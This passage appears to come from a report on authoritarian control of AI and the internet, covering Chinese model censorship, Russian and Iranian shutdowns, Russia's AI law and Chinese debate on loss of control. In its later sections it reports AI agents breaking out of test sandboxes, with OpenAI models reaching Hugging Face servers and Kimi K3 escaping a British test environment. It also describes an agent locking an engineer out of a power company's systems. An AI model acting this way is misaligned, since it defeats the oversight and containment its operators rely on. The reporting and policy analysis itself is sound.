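The evidence on smaller versions is mixed. DeepSeek made these by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Fortune (2025) ran one on a laptop that January, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs but would not discuss whether Xi had done anything bad. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's restrictions carry over to models distilled from it. Both findings may be right, because DeepSeek built some of the small models on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama, which no Chinese company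 had previously trained to refuse anything. Fortune's version is the same size as one of the Llama-based models.

A downloaded copy therefore keeps only the restrictions in its weights, and anyone who holds the weights can change those as well.

Many users will have no reason to do so. A German company that builds a customer-service assistant on a Chinese model is unlikely to check the assistant's answers about Xinjiang, and its customers may not know which model they are using. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unintentionally spread Chinese censorship this way.

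Censorship may also become harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to state-aligned descriptions in Chinese models that interpret images. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct false pro-China claims 53% of the time in an August test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources.

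### Why Beijing still favours open-weight models

China encourages companies to give their AI models away, even though its government worries about what chatbots tell people. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised support for open-source communities as part of a plan to spread AI through the economy. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

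There are strong economic reasons for letting anyone download Chinese models. A factory or hospital can adopt a free Chinese model without depending on an American supplier, and developers around the world will find its faults and improve it at their own expense. American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies short of computing power for serving foreign customers, but a foreign bank that downloads a model runs it on its own machines. NewsGuard reports that international banks, and public universities in the Middle East and Europe, increasingly prefer Chinese models because they are cheap and flexible. Their adoption gives China influence over technology abroad that it would not have if everyone used American models.

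Downloadable models threaten political control at home less than they seem to. The approval rules apply to companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, even if they downloaded the model from someone else. Private use is harder to control. A student in Wuhan could download a model, disconnect her computer from the internet and ask about 1989 without leaving any record with a company. But she would need a good computer, some technical skill and enough interest to bother. The experiment that gave Beijing students free VPNs suggests that few would be interested enough. Even if she did ask, a Chinese model might give her the official account.

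China blocked Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing models, in 2023, though Chinese sites carry some foreign models. Blocking all model downloads would mainly hurt engineers and businesses, much as blocking every VPN would have.

This calculation could change if powerful models ran easily on ordinary phones, because private use would then take much less effort. Companies may also become less willing to release their models' weights. Alibaba has released many open-weight models but has not released the weights of its flagship, Qwen3-Max.

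### The "lobsters"

In early 2026 Chinese officials had to respond to OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Users install it on their computers, connect it to a language model, and let it read files, send messages and operate other programs. Its mascot is a lobster, so Chinese users nicknamed these agents "lobsters" and called running one "raising a lobster". In March hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw.

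In February China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and leaks. In March the authorities told government agencies and state companies, including major banks, not to install it on office computers. At about the same time, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies for people building businesses with it.

The warnings were mostly about stolen passwords, leaked data and deleted files rather than forbidden opinions. Any government would worry about an agent that might wipe a bank's records. A private copy of OpenClaw also gave its user less independence than a private copy of a language model, because many users connected OpenClaw to a model on a company's servers, and that company could still filter requests or close an account.

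The authorities did not impose a general ban. The national guidelines that followed in May also combined warnings about agents with plans to spread their use.

### Do alignment methods help censors?

The methods that make a chatbot refuse to help organise a strike are largely the same as those that make it refuse to help build a bomb, and they do not determine whose intentions the model follows. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, are unintentionally building tools for censors.

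Ball and Hackemann examine each stage at which a developer can shape a model. Filtering the pre-training text is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot easily reproduce information that was missing from its training data. They also cite research showing that even Western models give censored answers in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship has shaped so much of the text available for training. In post-training, a developer can reward approved opinions in the same way as helpfulness or politeness.

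Hidden instructions are the cheapest and quickest method. Ball and Hackemann's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company. Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked, and Grok's answers soon changed, apparently because of new instructions. Some of the updates also led it to praise Hitler. So private owners can misuse these methods too, though the results may be crude.

Ball and Hackemann call a restriction misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it.

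Ball and Hackemann reject the conclusion that alignment research should stop. Some people might reach it by arguing that adults should be free to ask a chatbot for whatever they like, since nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, ways of getting round a model's refusals protect freedom, as VPNs do. In response, Ball and Hackemann point to reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help that unrestricted models could give terrorists, and the greater harm that more autonomous systems could do.

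Ball and Hackemann argue that legal protection of free speech depends on a state's ability and willingness to enforce it. They are answering a possible objection that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI by banning models and courts in democracies can protect free speech. The US Constitution might even protect a company that deliberately slanted its model's answers.

The point about bans also leaves out how much alignment methods help with the dictator's dilemma. If China could not train chatbots to refuse, it would have to ban them and lose the economic benefits, or rely mainly on filters outside the model. Post-training lets it keep a useful chatbot while restricting some of what the chatbot will do.

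Reworded requests currently get past the restrictions 74.5% of the time. Research that made refusals harder to get round would help to stop people from making bombs, but also from organising petitions. It is hard to see how a general method could do only one of these.

The argument applies less directly to research on keeping agents under control, because training an agent to let an engineer switch it off does not teach it to withhold facts about a massacre. A dictator would value an obedient agent, but hospitals and power companies need obedient agents too.

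Ball and Hackemann recommend more openness about how companies align their models, independent tests for censorship and political bias, public education, and competition among many models. These measures would help users in Munich more than users in Chengdu, who cannot easily switch to a Western chatbot. Their most practical alternative may be an open-weight model from abroad, if they can get a copy and a computer that can run it.

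## Russia and Iran: restricting the connection itself

Russians and Iranians grew used to foreign internet services before their governments built serious controls. Russians watched YouTube and messaged each other on WhatsApp, and Iranians ran small businesses on Instagram. Neither government could rely on these platforms to censor users, as China relies on Weibo, but both had power over the telecom operators that carried the traffic, so they have increasingly restricted the connection itself.

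### Filters inside the operators' networks

In 2018 the Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block Telegram, a messaging service whose founder had left Russia. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on rented Amazon and Google servers. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of these addresses, which disrupted unrelated shops and other businesses, but most Telegram users could still send messages. The regulator gave up in 2020.

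Russia's "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, requires operators to install filtering devices that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls remotely. The law also lets Roskomnadzor take over the routing of traffic in an emergency and, at least in principle, run the Russian internet separately from the rest of the world. Each device sits between an operator's customers and the wider internet. It tries to recognise which service a piece of data belongs to, even if the service has changed its address, and can then pass on, delay or discard the data. China's Great Firewall does much of its filtering at a few international gateways. Russia had too many links abroad for that, so it put filters inside the operators' networks and controls them centrally.

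The first big test came in March 2021, when Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter for failing to delete posts. The filter looked for domain names containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com, which contain the same string. The regulator has since become more skilful. YouTube became very slow in 2024, and officials blamed Google for neglecting its equipment in Russia. Some viewers may have believed them, which is an advantage of slowing a site over openly banning it.

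Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after invading Ukraine in 2022. It restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and the Kremlin confirmed in February 2026 that it had blocked WhatsApp altogether. The state's preferred replacement is Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK that also handles payments and government services. Since September 2025 shops have had to sell new phones with Max already installed. Max resembles WeChat, which became popular because people liked it, but Max is gaining users partly because the government is removing its rivals.

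### Mobile shutdowns and the allow list

Since May 2025 the authorities have also been switching off mobile internet across whole cities and regions. They say this prevents Ukrainian drones from using the mobile network to navigate. The shutdowns have reached places thousands of kilometres from the front, but Ukraine launched drones from lorries in Siberia in June 2025, so distance alone doesn't disprove the explanation.

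*Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 internet disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, or more than two a day. Most affected mobile internet and left wired connections working. Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider, which therefore has an interest in the subject. A man in the Vologda region told Pedler that he had resorted to changing the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother.

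To keep daily life going, the Russian government has drawn up an allow list of services that still work on a phone while everything else is unreachable. Censors used to have to find a site before they could block it, but under an allow list a new site is unreachable until someone approves it. dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) dates this shift to about 2024.

By 12 November 2026 the list contained more than 900 services, according to Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper. They include the technology company Yandex, the online shop Ozon, the government services portal and the national instant payment system. The digital ministry chooses popular Russian sites and others that officials propose, and the security agencies must approve the choices. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the list had almost reached its technical limit because operators' equipment could not handle a list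 of unlimited length.

Nine hundred entries is a short list for an economy of Russia's size. During a shutdown, a driver in Samara might still be able to find an address on Yandex's map and accept an instant payment, but not order a part from a small supplier whose site nobody has proposed for the list. A place on the list is also a commercial advantage, so companies have another reason to please the officials who control it.

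Some unapproved traffic gets past the list because operators recognise approved services largely by their internet addresses. Hosting companies often put many customers' sites in the same block of addresses, so a VPN seller who rents a server in the same block as an approved shop may get through. According to The Moscow Times' Russian service, the ministry told hosting companies in August 2026 to move the approved sites into separate blocks, a plan that the FSB, the main successor to the KGB, had already endorsed. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry was also pursuing approved sites that carried forbidden material, including advertisements for VPNs.

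### What the Russian shutdowns cost

Internet restrictions led Russians to go back to cash and paper maps. The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026) found that the restrictions in Moscow had angered people who rarely criticise the state, including lifestyle bloggers, pro-war reporters and regional governors. They relied on the same connections as everyone else. Governors near the border use Telegram to warn residents of attacks, and pro-war reporters reach most of their readers through it.

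Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, estimated that shutdowns cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, more than they cost any other country. Such estimates are rough because they multiply the length of a shutdown by the number of people affected and the assumed value of their online activity. They don't account for how well an allow list limits the damage, or how much business people postpone until the next day.

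### Iran's network for use during a shutdown

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a system of domestic data centres, connections and services that can work when the country is cut off from the global internet. Banks, government offices and Iranian messaging apps run on it. Domestic traffic is also cheaper for Iranians than foreign traffic, which encourages them to use the network even when the global internet is available.

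The network made long shutdowns more affordable for the government. Iran has had four especially severe ones:

| Start | Circumstances | Duration | Lowest traffic, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | About a week | About 5% |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | Several days | About 3% |
| 8 January 2026 | Nationwide protests | About three weeks | About 1% |
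| 28 February 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 88 days | Below 1% |

The monitoring group NetBlocks measured the first three. The length of the last comes from Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026), and the traffic figure from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). Traffic was back to 40% of its highest level of the year on 26 May.

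During the January shutdown, Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters while most Iranians could neither tell anyone abroad nor find out what was happening in the next city. The shutdown was meant to prevent collective action. The next one began on the day of the first American and Israeli attacks, and the government could plausibly give military reasons for it. But it continued for many weeks after the worst of the bombing, so fear of unrest was probably also a reason.

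A shutdown affects some Iranians less than others. Under tiered access, officials, selected journalists and some businesses get connections that the government filters lightly or not at all, often through special "white" SIM cards. Many Iranians learned how common these cards were in November 2025, when the social network X began showing which country each account connected from. Some public defenders of filtering turned out to be using X from Iran without a VPN. Tiered access partly solves the problem Russia had with its pro-war reporters, because it lets a government keep its supporters online, but it also shows everyone else who is favoured.

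During the 88-day shutdown, Bitcoin activity in Iran rose from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75%, although almost all other traffic had stopped. Bitcoin transactions use very little data, so a small number of privileged or satellite connections might have carried them. EconoTimes points out that the figures cannot show whether ordinary households could access their money.

### Satellite terminals

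A Starlink terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that communicates directly with satellites, bypassing Iran's operators. Smugglers had brought in perhaps 50,000 by January 2026, or about one for every 1,800 people. That is far too few to replace Iran's ordinary internet connections, but one terminal can serve a block of flats over Wi-Fi, and a single user can send out a video that millions of people abroad see. Much of the early video evidence of the January killings left Iran through Starlink.

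Iran made using Starlink a crime in 2025. The government later jammed the satellite signals in some areas, and police searched homes and rooftops for dishes. Like Soviet video recorders, Starlink terminals are in private homes, where the state has trouble finding them. But a terminal needs a clear view of the sky and sends out radio signals, so each use carries some risk of discovery. The terminals are much better for getting information out of Iran than for helping Iranians organise among themselves, because two neighbours can message each other only if both have a connection.

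### What the Iranian shutdowns cost

Calculations with a NetBlocks tool put the cost of the January shutdown at about $37 million a day. At that rate, 88 days would cost about $3.3 billion. That total is very uncertain, because bombing and sanctions were damaging the economy at the same time, and a shop without electricity loses little more when the internet also goes down. The opposition writer Miller (2026), in *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran*, accuses the government of sacrificing jobs and investment to keep control. The people who run the website that published this want the government gone, but losing foreign connections for three months very likely did serious harm to online sellers.

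The harm from Iran's shutdown continued after the internet returned. At the end of June, Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, reported that connections were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. Sahebi (2026), in *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not*, argues that the psychological harm also continued.

Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, said in September 2026 that filtering weakened the state's own security. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, he argued that mass use of VPNs reduces the government's control over online security, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. He has a point, because when millions of people send their traffic through unknown foreign servers, the police see less of it and hostile intelligence services may see more. Aref was arguing for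 looser filtering in the regime's own interest, though he also wanted Iran to keep its sovereignty online.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, cut Iran's internet score from 13 to 9 out of 100 in 2026, level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda. China received the same score even though its banks, shops and factories stayed online.

### Which chatbots people can use

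The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in Russia or Iran, so users there need a VPN, and often a foreign phone number or bank card, even when the government isn't blocking the chatbots. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek are easier to reach from Russia. A full internet shutdown cuts nearly everyone off from both American and Chinese chatbots.

This weakens an early argument that generative AI would defeat authoritarian propaganda. Ben Dubow, an analyst of how states manipulate the web, wrote in a 2023 essay for CEPA, an American research institute, that people would come to rely on chatbots for everyday tasks, and would listen when a chatbot they trusted inadvertently revealed the truth about Ukraine or Tiananmen. His point about trust still seems right, but the assistant a Russian uses every day may well come from a Russian company, which has a great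 deal to lose if its chatbot reveals such things. Since March 2022, spreading what the Russian authorities consider false information about the army has carried a sentence of up to 15 years in prison.

Russia's best-known domestic chatbots are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and Yandex's Alice, which runs on the company's own models, originally called YandexGPT. T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online shop Wildberries also have models. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested them all and concluded that every one except GigaChat was built on Alibaba's Qwen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) summarises these tests and quotes Yandex's documentation, according to which training from Qwen's weights takes about a tenth of the time that training from scratch would. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks, and its developers said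 DeepSeek had inspired its design.

Iran is further behind. In March 2025 its government presented a prototype of a national AI platform that Sharif University of Technology had helped develop. The developers said it used open-source components and would keep working if Iran lost its international connection. Like the National Information Network, the platform is a modest domestic service that becomes much more valuable when people can reach nothing else.

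### Russia's values test

Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law in July 2026. It covers "large fundamental models", defined as models with at least a billion parameters that can do many kinds of intellectual work. The original bill would have regulated the whole AI market, according to a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

The law creates two privileged categories of model. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" model may use foreign components if they are openly licensed. To enter either category, a model must pass an official check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 decree lists these values, which include patriotism, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The government still has to decide how to test a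 model for them.

| | Sovereign model | National model | Any other large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | None | Openly licensed ones | Any |
| Values check | Required | Required | Not required |
| Protection from copyright claims over training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on data from state systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use where the government reserves work for domestic models | Yes | Yes, unless the government insists on sovereign models | Only systems already in place, until September 2032 |

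The details come mainly from the text of the law, as quoted on the Russian programmers' forum LINUX.ORG.RU, and from Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The newspaper Izvestia also reports that foreign systems can use the transition period only if their data stays in Russia.

Unlike China's examination, Russia's check is required only for companies that want certain privileges, and others can still offer their models to the public. The rule is much weaker on paper, but it may be nearly as effective for the biggest developers, because they want state customers and need to train on books and newspapers without fearing a lawsuit.

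"We are not considering bans at all," Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said of foreign AI in June, according to the technology site Ferra. He wanted Russian products in government and critical infrastructure, but said private firms could use any technology. But www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the drafters moved the regulation of "cross-border" models, along with liability for what models produce, into later government rules. The government could therefore still restrict foreign models by decree.

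The law also has critics in the Russian industry. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, wrote that it ignored security, gave citizens no protection from automated decisions, and would entrench Sber and Yandex. Her company competes with them for state support, but it is fair to complain that the law requires tests for values and not for safety.

Iran has no comparable values test for chatbots. Its 2009 computer crimes law already lets the authorities punish people for forbidden online content. Its 2024 national AI strategy sets a goal of making Iran one of the ten leading countries in AI.

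### What the officials fear

Putin warned at a Sber conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people and shapes their thinking. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more Russian material for training, and called the issue a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking", Kommersant reported. He had complained about bias in Western AI at the same conference three years earlier.

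He also worried about depending on foreign software. Someone abroad might "press a button" and stop everything, he said, or might secretly use the software for their own purposes. According to Kommersant's other report, he recalled the foreign partners who had left Russia and put its companies in a difficult position.

Downloading Chinese weights protects Russia from being cut off, since Alibaba cannot switch off a copy on Yandex's computers, but it offers much less protection against foreign values. Yandex can train a Qwen-based model to give approved answers about Ukraine, but it may not find every attitude left over from the original training, and it has little commercial reason to look for Chinese official phrasing about Xinjiang. The law had to allow foreign components in "national" models, because otherwise hardly any Russian model would have qualified, but this also allows some of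 the influence that Putin warned about.

Putin also said that AI could amplify people's mistakes and malice, and that specialists were calling the previous month "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. Life.ru, a news site that receives money from the digital ministry, reported that he wanted clear rules on what AI may not do without a human. This is close to a concern about loss of control, but such rules cover what people authorise an agent to do and do not ensure that it will obey. According to RT, he also wanted Russia itself to check its models' safety and behaviour. RBC, a business news outlet, summarised him as wanting to avoid excessive bans.

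Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was more suspicious of AI safety rules. In August 2024, he told the new government that merely using AI was no advantage and that Iran had to master its deeper layers. Otherwise, he warned, foreign powers might create an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Iran would have to ask its permission. After decades of disputes over nuclear inspections, he saw an international AI safety body as another way to hold Iran back.

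### What a shutdown can do to a local model

Once people have downloaded an AI model, they can run it without an internet connection. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, is a file of about 4 gigabytes that an ordinary laptop can run. Over a home connection of 50 megabits a second, it downloads in about 11 minutes. If the authorities slow the connection to 100 kilobits a second, the download takes nearly four days, and a full shutdown prevents it entirely. But anyone who already has the file can copy it to a memory stick and pass it on, as people in the Soviet Union passed on samizdat.

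A shutdown therefore slows the spread of new models but does not affect existing copies. The largest open-weight models are harder to share this way because one with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. The machines that can run it also tend to be in companies and universities that the state can inspect.

Still, the government gets most of what it wants. A local chatbot can explain how to treat a wound or help word a leaflet, but it has no information about events after its training. Boris can use a model on his laptop to write Clara an invitation to the square, but he can't send it to her without a connection.

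A shutdown would be a poor defence against an AI agent that had got out of control. The agent in the power company could keep copying itself between machines inside the building, and in Iran it could still reach other organisations over the domestic network. Engineers working remotely might lose the connection they needed to stop it. Cutting links abroad might still help in an emergency by keeping an agent from spreading to another country or using a model on a foreign server.

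### Copying China without China's industry

A state doesn't need a strong AI industry to control what its domestic chatbots say. It can start from a free Chinese model, pay for some further training, add a filter for forbidden words and make companies responsible for the result. This costs far less than training a leading model from scratch. Russia could also write a Chinese-style examination for chatbots right away, since the Chinese standard is public.

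Making domestic chatbots so good that people stop looking for foreign ones is much harder. According to bne IntelliNews, Russian companies have a combined $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion or so for AI hardware. Four American companies were due to spend at least $635 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than 250 times as much. Sanctions keep the best chips out, and smuggling has shrunk from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Electricity companies around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres. Comparable Russian chips should arrive in 2029 or 2030, when they would already be out of date.

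Free Chinese models narrow the gap for users, but Russia cannot make Alibaba keep releasing them, and Alibaba already withholds its flagship. If the best Chinese models could no longer be downloaded, Russian companies would have to use ageing copies or pay for a service that a foreign company could switch off.

Russia can get some way towards China's arrangement because it has Yandex and VK, two large domestic companies that people already used before the state tightened its control. An allow list helps by letting people reach Yandex and little else. Iran has no such company, and many Iranians distrust the domestic messengers because they assume the security services read them. A state chatbot is likely to meet the same distrust, especially for questions people would not want an official to see.

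China also cut the Xinjiang region off from most of the internet for about ten months after deadly riots in 2009. It has not needed to do this to the whole country, because its companies can remove individual messages while leaving services such as payments running. Iran has much less control over individual messages, so in a crisis it cuts off nearly all internet access.

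## China's views on whether AI could escape human control

Chinese views differ on whether AI could escape human control. Government documents have treated it as a possibility since 2024, but the minister of state security left it off a list of six AI risks in September 2026. Two months later, a writer in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. Some of the country's most eminent computer scientists share this fear, while many of its engineers suspect that American warnings about extinction are meant to keep China behind.

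### From the 2024 framework to Xi's speech

Chinese authorities first described the danger explicitly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Western researchers worry about a similar sequence, though many don't think it requires self-awareness. For example, the agent that locked an engineer out of the power company's computers was acting only on an instruction to keep them running.

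In September 2025 the regulator released a longer version with a more specific scenario, in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The revision added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the aim was to guard against threats to human survival and development.

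Both versions are guidance and set no pass marks or penalties. The binding rules for chatbots and the May 2026 guidelines on agents set no test for loss of control either. Chinese standards allow a developer to commission an outside safety assessment, but none of these rules requires the developer of a powerful model to check before release whether the model can copy itself to another machine.

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch for both risks in the technology itself and risks from its use. Xi's speeches are not law, but officials treat them as instructions and repeat their phrases. One of his four main points was that AI must be "safe and controllable". Chinese officials have used that expression for years to describe computer equipment that no foreign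 government can tamper with or cut off, so an official who repeats it may be thinking of American suppliers rather than AI that escapes human control.

In the same month, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote of the incident on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that something people had long feared had finally happened. In Zhong's account, the models had no malice and were just too single-minded about their task. Zhong also pointed out that a company could make every sentence an AI produces safe and still not make the results of its actions safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined. China's chatbot examination has this limitation,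 though Zhong did not mention it.

Zhong cited the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real, and blamed the incident on America's market-led approach. But the problem is not confined to America. A few weeks later, The Straits Times reports, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment.

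### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for espionage and for catching foreign spies. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on AI in a government magazine. The financial website JRJ (2026) gives his six risks:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use faked recordings, AI-written articles and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism.
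2. Cyberattack. American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies gather data with AI, while Chinese users give away sensitive information through foreign chatbots and insecure "lobsters".
4. Technology monopoly. Leading countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
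5. Social governance. Opaque or sabotaged systems may reinforce prejudice, it may be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision, and laws keep falling behind the technology.
6. Warfare. AI helps armies identify targets and make decisions, as in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

The list does not include loss of control. Most of the risks involve people using AI against China or keeping it from China. The fifth risk, not knowing whom to blame for an AI system's decision, comes closest, but that is a different problem from being unable to stop the system. Even with the "lobsters", Chen worries that an outsider might take over the agent remotely. He does not mention the possibility that it might act against its owner's wishes by itself.

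This probably reflects Chen's job more than a change in government policy. He is responsible for catching spies, so he will think of enemies first, and the Cyberspace Administration had not withdrawn its framework. English-language coverage of the essay differed in emphasis. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) highlighted the threat to the regime, while China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) emphasised Chen's call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen also wanted development, and in the essay's opening, translated by Cowhig (2026), he called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

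### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better systems, which design better ones still, until machines are far more capable than people. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.

In an essay on global AI governance that the journal *Qiushi* posted on 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of breaking free from human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations, and might even create a major risk to human survival. Qing called this more alarming than the dangers listed just before it, which included faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons.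 The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article on 27 November.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (quoted in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of reactions by the AI researcher Jacques Thibodeau; jacquesthibs, 2026). *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, and officials read it to learn which ideas the leadership approves of. A ministry official who wants money for research on loss of control can now quote the Party's journal in the application.

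jacquesthibs notes that other readers may take the passage as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Much supports this reading. The journal lists no office or institution for Qing Yuan. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and Qing never suggests slowing AI down. Far more of the essay is about unequal access to AI and about unnamed states that use export controls to divide the world's AI industry. It cites World Bank figures that put 87% of large models in a few rich countries. Qing recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These are odd first steps for someone who thinks extinction may be close, although Qing explains that rival powers need to build trust first.

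Translating the essay's *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion" is also open to dispute, because *baofa* can also mean an outbreak or a surge. Some Chinese readers therefore read the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence. But Qing connects the burst with AI acquiring goals of its own, so the danger is loss of control under either translation.

The warning was also useful in diplomacy. Qing then argues that such risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone, and so makes a case for the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The journal posted the essay three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The government's fear may still be sincere, even if it is also convenient.

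Sheehan is right that the outlet matters, but the idea was not new. The commentary on the regulator's website had already linked loss of control to human survival, and in July Zhong Yan had called the risk real. A binding rule, such as one requiring companies to show that a powerful model shuts down when ordered to, would be much better evidence of a policy shift, but the essay contains no such proposal.

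### The scientists who fear extinction

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 2024 he and other Chinese researchers co-wrote an article in *Science* with Hinton and other Western researchers, warning that unchecked AI development could end in the extinction of humanity. Yao is in good standing with the Chinese government, and Xi wrote to him that year to praise his work in training young scientists.

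Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the United Nations Security Council that year that humans had not given a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, a practical reason to protect them. On this view, a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them, much as road builders destroy anthills without hating ants.

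In January 2026, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In April, Zeng and Xue Lan, a leading Chinese expert on AI governance, joined a panel on extinction risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Several Chinese websites carried a commentary on the panel.

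Scientists and policy experts with similar concerns helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes that acts as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. So far it has mainly represented China in conversations with foreigners. It is not a regulator and cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model for testing. However, several of the people involved advise the government, so they may have more influence than the association's limited powers suggest.

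### Different kinds of doubt

Some influential people have thought that large models were overrated. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in May 2024 that human-level AI was more than ten years away, and that he feared progress was too slow. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing and sits on a national political advisory body, has compared systems that learn from masses of data to parrots, which repeat things without understanding them. Officials have also questioned the spending. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars.

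Such doubts are harder to hold now that AI agents break into computers on their own initiative, and Chinese companies increasingly talk as if they expect AI to become much more capable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) refers to a leaked transcript of the meeting. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who believes this would worry much more about jobs and misuse than about extinction.

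Chinese researchers also tend to imagine a different route to AGI. Zilan Qian, in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, contrasts the American idea of software rapidly improving software with a Chinese expectation that human-level intelligence will need experience of the physical world, for example through robots. Robots break and take time to learn to pick things up, so if the Chinese researchers are right, engineers will have longer to notice that something is going wrong. Qian suspects that both countries are imagining a future that suits what they already have plenty of, which is chips in America and factories in China.

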